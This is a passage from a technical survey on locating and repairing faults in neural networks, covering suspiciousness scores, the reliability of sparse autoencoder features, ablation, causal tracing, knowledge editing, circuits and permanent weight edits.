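After the split, Ochiai ranks the harmless feature first, because each of the features that cause the failures is active on only a third of them. Tarantula still ranks those features above the harmless one, because it gives its highest score to any feature that is active on some failures and on no passed tests.

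Feature absorption, in which a general feature stops being active wherever a more specific one takes over, is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The SAE can represent "lion" with one active feature instead of two by including the first-letter information in the "lion" direction and leaving the general feature at zero.

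Suppose that a model fails on words that start with L because of how it represents that letter. Of 50 failures, ten each are on "lion", "lemon", "ladder" and "lamp", which all have absorbing features of their own, and ten are on rarer words, which activate the general L feature instead. If none of these five features is active on a passed test, each gets an Ochiai score of 0.45. The investigator sees features for an animal, a fruit and two household objects tied with the general L feature, which is the one that corresponds to the fault. Ablating the general feature wouldn't identify the cause either, because it would affect only the ten rarer words.

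### Features that miss their own subject

A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that it seems to be about, even when no other feature has obviously absorbed them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages that also activated it.

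They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested did well, but of 1,347 with very good automatic descriptions, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor passages don't explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from ones that did, against 83% for genuine examples. The results may not hold for the roughly four-fifths of this dictionary that the test excluded because the features were rare or needed a long context.

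A feature for harmful requests might be active on only half of them. If a model fails on every harmful request and on nothing else, the feature's Ochiai score is 0.71 instead of 1. More importantly, ablating the feature can't change the other half of the failures, because the feature is already zero on those requests.

Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity in that study. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a more specific cause in TopK SAEs, where only the k strongest features can be active at once. They tested whether features in GPT-2 stayed active when the text was rephrased without changing its meaning. For fairly rare features, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary size made little difference. A larger k let in more features that barely ranked in the top k, and a small change in wording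 could drop them from it. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have meant picking the less reliable dictionary.

### Faults in the error term

We can blame an SAE's features only for what the SAE reconstructs. If the dictionary has no feature for the direction behind a fault, that direction ends up partly in the error term e = h − ĥ and partly in other features that overlap with it.

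Leask and colleagues show the effect for the phrase "make sure", which had a feature in a dictionary of 1,536 features but none in a dictionary of 768. Where the larger dictionary's feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29. The larger dictionary's error also rose, but only half as much. On average, the pattern was similar for all 657 features the smaller dictionary lacked.

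A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss most of the features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all from among the most common. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent, unlike those in real networks, so the percentages may not carry over. But the pattern is consistent with Muhamed and colleagues' finding that rare features were missing from real dictionaries.

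An investigator can treat the error term as one more suspect. The estimate that Marks and colleagues use for dictionary features also works here, and says that removing e changes the model's behaviour m by about

−e · ∂m/∂h

Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 4 points, and removing the suspicious features would reduce that lead by 1 point, while removing the error term e would reduce it by 3. Most of the fault is then outside the dictionary. The estimate doesn't show what e contains, so the next step would be to train a larger dictionary or a specialized one like those Muhamed and colleagues trained.

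### Dictionaries with random directions

If SAEs find the network's own features, they should do much better than dictionaries that can't find them. Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of restricted SAE. The first had random decoder directions that training couldn't change. The second let training move each decoder direction, but its cosine similarity with its random start had to stay at or above 0.8. The third had random, fixed encoder directions. The table shows the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a concept. Editing is a version of the RAVEL test, which measures how well an intervention changes one fact while preserving others.

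| SAE | Variance rebuilt | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The features of the second kind also had automatic descriptions nearly as accurate as those of the fully trained SAE, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped SAEs match the trained ones, which slightly overstates their results. In their significance tests, the trained SAEs were better at rebuilding variance in all 30 comparisons, and at probing and editing in about two-thirds. In a later layer, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, roughly what a method that changes nothing would get, so the tie there is very weak evidence that the two kinds of SAE are equally good.

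Keeping a direction near its random start also leaves more freedom than it seems to. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can have 36% of its squared length in a direction learned during training. But when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves only about 10%, the editing score was still 0.68.

The editing test may explain part of this. Training uses the answers the model ought to give to pick which features to swap, from more than 70,000. With so many directions available, even random ones may combine into a useful edit. A good score would then be partly due to the selection, which can also happen when somebody searches a dictionary for the features that best repair a fault. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features stay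 close to their random starting directions.

### Features that fit by chance

Searching a large dictionary also turns up features that appear related to a model's failures only by chance. If none of 32,000 features is related to the failures, but each has a 5% chance of appearing related, about 1,600 will. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a statistical method, to limit these false discoveries.

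A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but is made without looking at the labels, so it can't contain any extra information about them. A classifier then gets both sets of features and gives each a weight. The score of feature j is

W_j = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to do worse than its knockoff as to do better, so the number of features scoring below −t estimates how many useless ones score above t. The method picks the lowest t for which the number below −t, plus one, is at most 10% of the number above t.

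Enkhbayar tried this on the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and 129 features passed. To use it on faults, one would replace the labels with "passed" and "failed". The 10% is an average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false. The 10% also depends on imitating the features' distribution well, and Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are zero most of the time.

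Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but a classifier that favours few features may ignore one because another carries the same information. Knockoffs also test only whether a feature is associated with the labels, so a random direction that happened to track sentiment would rightly pass, even if the network did not use it.

### Dictionaries against simple probes

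In 2025, SAEs did badly against simpler methods in comparisons that included AxBench and the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Peng and colleagues report that on the classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, SAEs gave no advantage even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by lowering the priority of SAE research.

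The results with few training examples are the most relevant to whether dictionary features belong to the network. If the SAE had a feature for basketball players, a classifier would only have to find it, which should take fewer examples than learning a direction from scratch. SAE features gave no such advantage, which suggests that the dictionary often doesn't contain the concept as a single clean feature.

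These results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts. When researchers used SAEs to find concepts that predict clicks on news headlines, for example, a feature only had to suggest a property worth checking. But this defence doesn't justify blaming the feature itself for a fault in the network.

Other researchers have tried to fix the defects. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their close competitors when the wording changes, which raised the sensitivity of the rarer features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionary was more stable and rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. However,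 selecting for stability could also discard rare features that some faults depend on.

Perhaps the best defence of dictionary features is that a successful ablation is evidence no matter where the feature came from. If setting a feature to zero stops the failures and leaves other behaviour intact, the network must have been using something along that direction.

But success doesn't show that the feature is the right unit. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. For one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of the features learned from 50 million. Yet all the SAEs scored about the same on a test of whether ablating the features for one class affects mainly that class. Dictionaries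 with almost no features in common can therefore support about equally selective ablations, as in the example where projecting out either d_1 or d_2 weakened the same fault.

### What a feature must pass before it takes the blame

Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes. Blaming a feature for a fault is a strong claim, so a good description or an accurate probe isn't enough. The evidence above suggests five tests:

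1. **Other dictionaries.** Train SAEs with several seeds and at least one other size. The feature should reappear, or its direction should lie in a small subspace that does.
2. **Rewording.** Rephrase the failing inputs. The feature should stay active for as long as the failures continue.
3. **Chance.** The link with the failures should survive a correction for the number of features searched, and should hold on failures that played no part in the search.
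4. **Ablation against a random dictionary.** Ablating the feature should stop new failures. It should also work clearly better than the best feature from a dictionary with random directions, chosen by the same search and changing the activations by the same amount.
5. **The error term.** Removing the feature should account for more of the wrong answer than removing e does.

Tests 1 and 4 require training more dictionaries, which takes little compute for Pythia-70M but a lot for a large model. The SHIFT experiment would be a good place to try them. If 55 features from a random dictionary repaired the biased classifier as well as the original 55 did, SHIFT's success would provide little evidence about the network's own features.

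If the suspect features from two dictionaries differ and only one passes the test, that one is the better candidate. If both pass, the investigator can ablate one and check whether the other still affects the failures. If it doesn't, the two probably share the direction that causes the failures, and averaging them should make that direction clearer. If it does, the fault may have two causes. If neither passes, the fault may be in the error term, or in a combination of features that no dictionary includes as a single feature.

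## Whether finding a fault tells where to repair it

A neuron or dictionary feature can be a real part of the network, take part in a failure and still be a poor place to repair it. Researchers call a unit "responsible" for a failure in three different senses:

- The unit is active when the network fails, which is what a suspiciousness score measures.
- The output changes when someone ablates the unit.
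- The failure stops when someone edits the unit, and the network's correct behaviour survives.

These can point to three different units. Take the digit network that misreads some 1s as 7s because of a long stroke at the top. Suppose it answers "7" when

h_1 − 2h_3 − 0.5 > 0

and "1" otherwise. Neuron 1 detects the bar at the top, and its activation is 1 on every 7 and on every misread 1. Neuron 2 responds to thick pen strokes, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't appear in the formula. Neuron 3 detects the short line that some people draw at the foot of a 1. It computes ReLU(x − 0.6), where x is the strength of that line. In the misread 1s x is only 0.5, so neuron 3 stays at zero.

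The test set has fifty 7s and forty 1s that the network reads correctly, and ten 1s that it misreads. Neuron 2 is active on the ten misread 1s and on ten of the 7s. Neuron 3 is active on five of the correctly read 1s.

| Neuron | Ochiai | Zero ablation | Changing the threshold or outgoing weight to fix the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bar at the top) | 0.41 | Fixes 10, breaks 50 | Fixes 10, breaks 50 |
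| 2 (thick strokes) | 0.71 | No effect | Fixes 10, breaks 10 |
| 3 (foot of a 1) | 0 | No effect | Fixes 10, breaks none |

Neuron 2 has the highest suspiciousness score, neuron 1 is the only one whose ablation matters, and neuron 3 is the best one to edit. Lowering neuron 3's threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 gives it an activation of 0.4 on the misread 1s, which lowers the total from 0.5 to −0.3.

An editor who could also rewrite incoming weights could repair the network at any of the three. Neuron 2, for instance, could become a second detector for the foot of a 1. So how much the location matters depends partly on how much the edit can change.

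### Activity and ablation

The best-known early comparison of the first two senses is by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how strongly each unit of an image classifier favours one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's error rose.

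Selectivity hardly predicted the damage. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, where more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and in later layers the two were unrelated.

Selectivity relates a unit's activity to classes, whereas a suspiciousness score relates it to failures. But both describe when a unit is active, which in these networks was a poor guide to what the network would lose without that unit. Morcos and colleagues also caution that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features. A neuron that detects dog noses could help the network recognize many breeds of dog and still have low class selectivity.

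Later work suggests that this caveat matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study by Ukita in which ablating units that respond to lines at a particular angle did more damage than ablating less selective ones. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes a similar result for language. Researchers ranked neurons by their weight in a linear classifier that detected linguistic properties. Ablating the highest-ranked neurons harmed grammatical tagging more than ablating the same share of the lowest-ranked.

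### Copies and backups

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a finding by Morcos and colleagues that ablating a single neuron usually has little effect on accuracy. The ablated neuron may do little, or other neurons may make up for its loss.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 when a wheel is present, and the next layer detects a wheel if their sum is above 0.5. Ablating either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the layer still detects the wheel and neither neuron appears responsible for the detection. Ablating both stops the network from detecting wheels.

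A backup can also stay silent until the network needs it. Suppose a neuron in one layer has activation h_1 = x, and a neuron in a later layer computes

h_2 = ReLU(x − h_1)

Normally h_2 is zero, but if someone ablates the first neuron, h_2 rises to x, and a layer that reads the sum h_1 + h_2 receives the same value as before. Neither ablation of the first neuron nor a suspiciousness score for the second then indicates a fault. Holding h_2 at zero during the ablation would show what the first neuron contributes. That wouldn't help with the two wheel neurons, which an investigator would have to ablate together.

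There is evidence of such redundancy in trained networks. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* cites a study in which ablating two neurons together often did more damage than the two separate ablations combined. Redundancy may also have affected the results on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a follow-up study confirmed those results when it ablated single units, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when it ablated many units together.

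Ablation therefore often understates how much a component contributes to a failure. A repair that silences a neuron causing the failure may leave the failure in place, and an investigator who concludes that the neuron did not contribute will then look for the cause in the wrong place.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared a causal measure of where a fact is stored in a model with how well edits to that fact worked. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly, such as that Paris is in France.

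They located each fact by causal tracing. The experimenter adds noise to the tokens for "Paris", which makes the model lose the answer, and then restores the original activations of a few neighbouring layers at one token. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If the probability of "France" is 0.9 originally, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after the restoration, the effect is 0.5, because the restoration recovers half of the lost probability. A large effect suggests that the restored layers carry the fact.

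Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues, to make the model give a false answer instead. ROME changes the output matrix of one MLP block, and Meng and colleagues had chosen the block with the help of causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tried the method at nine layers and measured what fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved.

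At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 0.1 point on its own is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those comparisons the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. The main result also held for a second model and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

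Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all of them add to the same residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing may correctly identify the layers that carry a fact without showing which one to edit.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found a looser connection between tracing and editing in newer models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to MLP blocks in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Edits also worked best at that token and in roughly the same layers, but the match was not exact, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying different ones.

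These results are compatible. Tracing averaged over many facts can narrow the search to a type of block, a token and a broad range of layers, but tracing one fact doesn't show which layer to edit for that fact. An edit can also fail at a good location. In the diffusion models, edits at the same place worked for one-token answers but were much less reliable for longer ones. This happened because Park and Jo had optimized the edits with the whole answer masked, whereas the model fills in an answer step by step. Also optimizing them for partly filled answers restored much of the performance.

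All of this concerns whole layers and facts that the models had right. Neurons and real faults could behave differently.

### When a successful edit is evidence

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is, even if locating the behaviour doesn't show where to edit. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention blocks.

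The researchers began with an existing method. It trains a linear classifier on each head to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, picks the 16 heads where the classifier is most accurate, and shifts their outputs towards those for truthful answers. This made the model's answers more truthful. The researchers then did the same to 16 random heads, in 16 separate trials, with much worse results (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Truthfulness seemed to be in the 16 chosen heads.

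Next, they replaced the simple shift with the best edit they could find. For each layer it adds

(a·o) W b

to the residual stream, where o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W is the matrix that writes those outputs to the stream, and a and b are learned vectors. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set the entries of b for every other head to zero. They trained the vectors to make truthful answers more likely than untruthful ones.

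With this edit, changing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but changing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each matched the result for the whole model on their own. The classifier wasn't especially accurate on any of the five.

About one random head in five allows a successful edit. Even if the responsible head always allowed one, a successful edit should therefore raise the odds that a head is responsible by a factor of at most 24/5, or about five. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 24 heads.

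However, only b is confined to the chosen heads. The vector a can read every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through a random head may still use information about truthfulness from the others. The random heads may therefore be less capable on their own than the result suggests. But a repair that rewrites a neuron's incoming weights can similarly draw on information the neuron didn't use before, which is how the thick-stroke neuron could become a detector for something else.

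The result also casts doubt on some of the evidence for blaming neurons. In SHARPEN's tests, repairing random neurons barely affected a backdoor. Editing random heads seemed almost as ineffective in Wang and Veitch's experiments, until a stronger edit worked about as well on them as on the heads picked out by localization. A more powerful optimizer might also make repairs to SHARPEN's random neurons more effective.

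### Circuits for whole tasks

Repair tools usually look for a set of units, so it matters whether the set stays the same across inputs and whether other behaviours depend on it. Li and Subramani (2026) measured both in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five language models with 2 to 4 billion weights and six tasks, including addition, science questions and working out which of two people is receiving something.

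For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers selected the 10% of units that contributed most to the right answer. The task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They define reuse as the average share of an example's selected units that belong to this circuit. If 100 units are selected for an example and four of them are in the circuit, the share for that example is 4%.

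To measure specificity, they ablated the circuits one at a time and compared accuracies:

specificity gap = loss from ablating the task's own circuit − average loss from ablating another task's circuit

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and ablating other circuits lowers it by an average of 25, the gap is 35 points. A gap of zero means that ablating the addition circuit lowers the score by the same amount as ablating other circuits does on average.

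The table shows the averages for Gemma 2 2B, the model on which SAE features were also tested. "Components" are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the gap is a percentage of the accuracy before ablation.

| Units | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | over 90% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The same components recur from example to example, but they also recur across tasks, so identifying them doesn't help locate a fault in a particular task. Neurons and features are fairly specific to a task but differ greatly between examples. Across all five models, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Selecting 10% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B means taking about 24,000, many of which may hardly matter, but neurons were reused far less than components at every circuit size from 1% to 30%.

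On these measures, dictionary features have little advantage over neurons. Their circuits are about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. The features may be at some disadvantage in this comparison, because the SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance in their error terms, which Li and Subramani did not ablate.

Removing a circuit specific to one task can still harm other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the six tasks lost at least 55% of their accuracy after ablation of their own neurons or features, but those four still lost 26 to 31% after ablation of another task's circuit.

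The task with two people shows that a shared circuit can be misleading. Ablating its 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's top features made the right name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick the right name vary between examples. Averaging over many failures could similarly hide the units that matter.

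The choice of method also affects which units an investigator blames. Li and Subramani located circuits with both RelP and EAP-IG, which averages derivatives over several points. For the same task, the two methods' neuron circuits shared only 16% of their combined neurons. For circuits of components the overlap was 23%, lower than the average of 56% between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Two investigators studying the same model, task and data could therefore blame mostly different neurons if they used different methods.

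These circuits describe how models get answers right. A single recurring fault, such as a backdoor, may involve a more stable set of neurons than a whole task does.

### What localization still offers

A defender of localization can reply that a fault can be repaired even if no single component is responsible for it. Choosing a small set of units narrows the search for new weights and limits how much of the network the edit can change. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a similar view of unlearning, the removal of particular information from a trained model. It treats localization as one input to deciding which weights to update.

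The strongest support for this reply comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the right location in advance. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained language models with 1 and 7 billion weights on invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only a randomly chosen 5% of the weights that could hold them. The models were meant to forget the details of three groups and retain the rest.

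Current unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues specified the correct weights to change, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details well and resisted such attacks.

Planting the information this way avoids judging one localization method by another, which would be circular because agreement between them wouldn't show that either was right. But it also makes the problem easier, because the details to be forgotten and those to be kept were in separate weights. Nobody can assume this about information a model has learned in the ordinary way.

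Another controlled study, described in the unlearning survey *SoK* (2025), found that changing randomly selected regions worked as well as changing the localized ones. The two findings may be compatible. Edits in many different places may stop a model from giving an answer, while removing the information itself may require finding where it is.

An edit in a well-chosen location can still do harm. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from the rest lost it with less damage to what they were supposed to retain.

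The defender's reply doesn't show that choosing the most suspicious neurons helps, because any 200 neurons, even random ones, would narrow the search and limit the edit just as much. To show that it does, researchers need to run the same repair on an equal number of random neurons.

The random units should come from the same layers as the suspicious ones, and both repairs should use equally strong optimizers and the same limit on the size of the change. DeepFault's random baseline matched the layers but involved no repair. The researchers should draw many random sets, as Wang and Veitch did, because a few may work by luck. They should also test on failures that were not used in the repair, as Gu and colleagues did for MINT.

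Suppose that repairing the 200 suspicious neurons fixes 90% of new failures and breaks 1% of correct answers. If repairing random sets of 200 neurons fixes 10% of the failures, the scores pointed to a better place to intervene. If repairing random sets also fixes 90% but breaks 6% of correct answers, the scores weren't needed to fix the failures, but using them broke fewer correct answers. If random sets match both figures, the repair works, but choosing neurons by their scores didn't improve it.

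## Whether repairing single neurons is coherent

Comparing suspicious neurons with random ones can show which are better places to repair a network. It can't show whether repairing a neuron makes sense when the neuron also does other work. That depends on what the repair is meant to achieve, and people who talk about repairing a neuron could mean any of three things:

- The repair corrects what the neuron represents.
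- The repair stops the failures and does little damage elsewhere.
- The repair makes the network satisfy a stated property, such as "never turn towards another aircraft that is close".

### Correcting what a neuron means

The idea of correcting a neuron's meaning comes from software, where a faulty line such as "age > 18" has a single purpose. A neuron that only detects the bar at the top of a 7 also has something like a purpose. If it misses faint bars, lowering its threshold would correct it.

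If a neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles, nothing in the network makes one response correct and the other a mistake. Stopping it from responding to poles might improve the network's results on one kind of picture and worsen them on another, but it wouldn't make the neuron itself more correct. In this sense, repairing a neuron with several unrelated meanings isn't a coherent idea.

It might be coherent for part of a neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, split a neuron according to what made it active. They take the 100 images that activate it most and estimate how much each neuron i in the previous layer contributed:

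R_i = a_i · ∂a/∂a_i

Here a is the activation of the neuron under study and a_i is the activation of neuron i. Each image gives one list of contributions. K-means clustering sorts the lists into groups, and each group becomes a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the group whose average list is closest to its own. The method separated hairy dogs from mazes in one neuron of an image classifier, and lipstick from boars in another.

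Dreyer and colleagues tested the groups with CLIP, a model that can measure how similar two images are. The groups were more coherent than those from an earlier method, which clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in a picture, including things that don't affect the neuron. However, PURE uses only a neuron's strongest activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in language models are cleanest in that range. Someone also has to choose the number of groups.

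PURE doesn't edit the network, and Dreyer and colleagues leave correcting models to future work. But if dogs and mazes activate a neuron through different inputs, an engineer could split it into two real neurons with the same outgoing weights. One would keep the incoming weights for dogs and the other would keep those for mazes. A repair could then change one neuron without changing the other.

The split isn't always exact. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(d + m − 1), where d is the evidence for a dog and m is the evidence for a maze. If both are 0.8, the original neuron's activation is 0.6, but the two new neurons, ReLU(d − 1) and ReLU(m − 1), both stay at zero. If dogs and mazes share inputs, the engineer can't neatly divide the weights between the two new neurons.

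### Changing one weight instead of silencing a neuron

In the layer that stores three features in two neurons, ablating neuron 2 made feature 3, which causes the failures, indistinguishable from the harmless feature 2. A smaller edit avoids this. Suppose each feature reaches each neuron through its own incoming weight. Setting only the weight from feature 3 to neuron 2 to zero gives

h_1 = f_1 − f_2/2 − f_3/2 and h_2 = (√3/2)f_2

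The table compares the edits when one feature is active at a time, with strength 1.

| Edit | Feature 1's readout when present | Feature 2's readout when present | Feature 3's readout when present | False readout of feature 2 when feature 3 is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate neuron 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Remove feature 3's input to neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
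| Remove feature 3's input to both neurons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing one weight leaves features 1 and 2 intact, so repairing neuron 2 can do less damage than ablating it. But the edit doesn't remove feature 3 completely, because neuron 1 still carries part of it. That part also makes feature 2 appear weakly present when it isn't.

A different value for the weight wouldn't solve this. Let a be neuron 2's activation when only feature 3 is present. Before the ReLU, the readouts of features 2 and 3 are then

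1/4 + (√3/2)a and 1/4 − (√3/2)a

The two readouts always add up to 1/2, so at least one is always 1/4 or more. If the next layer ignores readouts below 0.6, as in the earlier example with two features at once, changing neuron 2's response to feature 3 is a complete repair for inputs with a single active feature. If the next layer responds to anything above 0.2, no change to that one weight is enough. Changing one weight at each neuron does remove feature 3 completely, so completely removing a feature can require a coordinated edit to every neuron that carries it.

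In a real network, a feature seldom has an incoming weight of its own. If a feature reaches the layer along a unit vector r, replacing a neuron's incoming weights w with w − (w·r)r stops the neuron from responding to that feature. This edit can change many of the neuron's weights, and it also changes the neuron's response to any other feature whose direction is not orthogonal to r.

### Writing a direction into the weights

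People who blame directions can also make their repairs permanent. Suppose a matrix W turns an input x into an output y = Wx, and an engineer wants to remove whatever the output contains along a direction v of length one. At run time this means replacing y with

y − (v·y)v = (I − vvᵀ)Wx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Because the correction is itself a matrix, the engineer can multiply it into the weights in advance:

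W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

Any constant vector the layer adds needs the same correction. The edited network then gives the same output on every input as the original network with the run-time edit, and it needs no extra parts.

In an MLP block's output matrix, the edit removes the part of each neuron's outgoing weights that lies along the direction v. With v = (0.6, 0.8), a neuron with outgoing weights (1, 2) has a component of 2.2 along v, so its weights become (−0.32, 0.24). A neuron with outgoing weights (4, −3) doesn't change, because its weights are perpendicular to v. Exactly perpendicular weights are unlikely in a trained network, so the edit changes nearly every neuron in the block. Repairing a direction therefore also means repairing neurons, with the direction determining how much each one changes.

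In a transformer, this edit may not remove v from the residual stream, because other blocks also write to the stream and may write along v. Removing the direction from the stream means editing all their output matrices too. The edit also acts on every input, so it weakens any feature whose direction overlaps with v, as projecting out w_3 did in the three-feature example.

Ablating a dictionary feature is more selective. If z_j is the feature's strength, d_j its decoder column and the researcher keeps the SAE's error term, ablation replaces h with

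h − z_j d_j, where z_j = σ(u_j·h + b_j)

and u_j is the feature's row of the encoder. When the feature is inactive, z_j is zero and nothing changes. No matrix can reproduce this, because whether the correction applies depends on the input. An extra neuron can, with incoming weights u_j, constant b_j and outgoing weights −d_j. For an SAE that uses ReLU, somebody who wants to ablate one feature can therefore discard the rest of the dictionary. A TopK SAE is less convenient, because one has to calculate all the features to know which k are the strongest.

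In both cases the network gains a new module, whereas editing the weights leaves its architecture unchanged. To prove something about the repaired network, a verifier (a program that checks properties mathematically) must handle the new module too.

### Permanent edits to an image classifier

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses dictionary features to edit image classifiers permanently. The main experiments use a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Flovik trains an autoencoder on the 512 numbers that enter the network's last layer, picks a feature, and suppresses it by shrinking the last layer's weights:

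w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here w_ij is the weight from coordinate j to class i, c_j is the jth entry of the feature's decoder column, and α sets the strength of the edit. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature.

SALVE shrinks every weight from a coordinate in proportion to how much the feature uses that coordinate, rather than removing the feature's direction. Suppose the feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6) and a class has weights (1, −1). A second feature, along the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8), adds 1.4 to the class's score. Projecting out the first feature would leave that contribution unchanged. With α = 1, SALVE changes the weights to (0.2, −0.4), which reduces the contribution to 0.44. SALVE is therefore closer to an edit of many neurons guided by a direction, and it can harm other features that use the same neurons.

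Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. An adapted version of ROME, the fact-editing method from the localization experiments, did about as well, and so did changing the SAE feature at run time. Training the autoencoder from ten different random starts gave somewhat different dictionaries, but the edits had similar effects. Side effects were larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

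Making a network unable to recognize churches removes an ability rather than repairing a fault, and it is an easy test of whether an edit has side effects. The ROME edit changes almost only the weights for "church", and lowering the church score can't make the network mistake a golf ball for a petrol pump. SALVE rescales the weights for all the classes, so its small side effects are better evidence that an edit can leave other classes largely intact.

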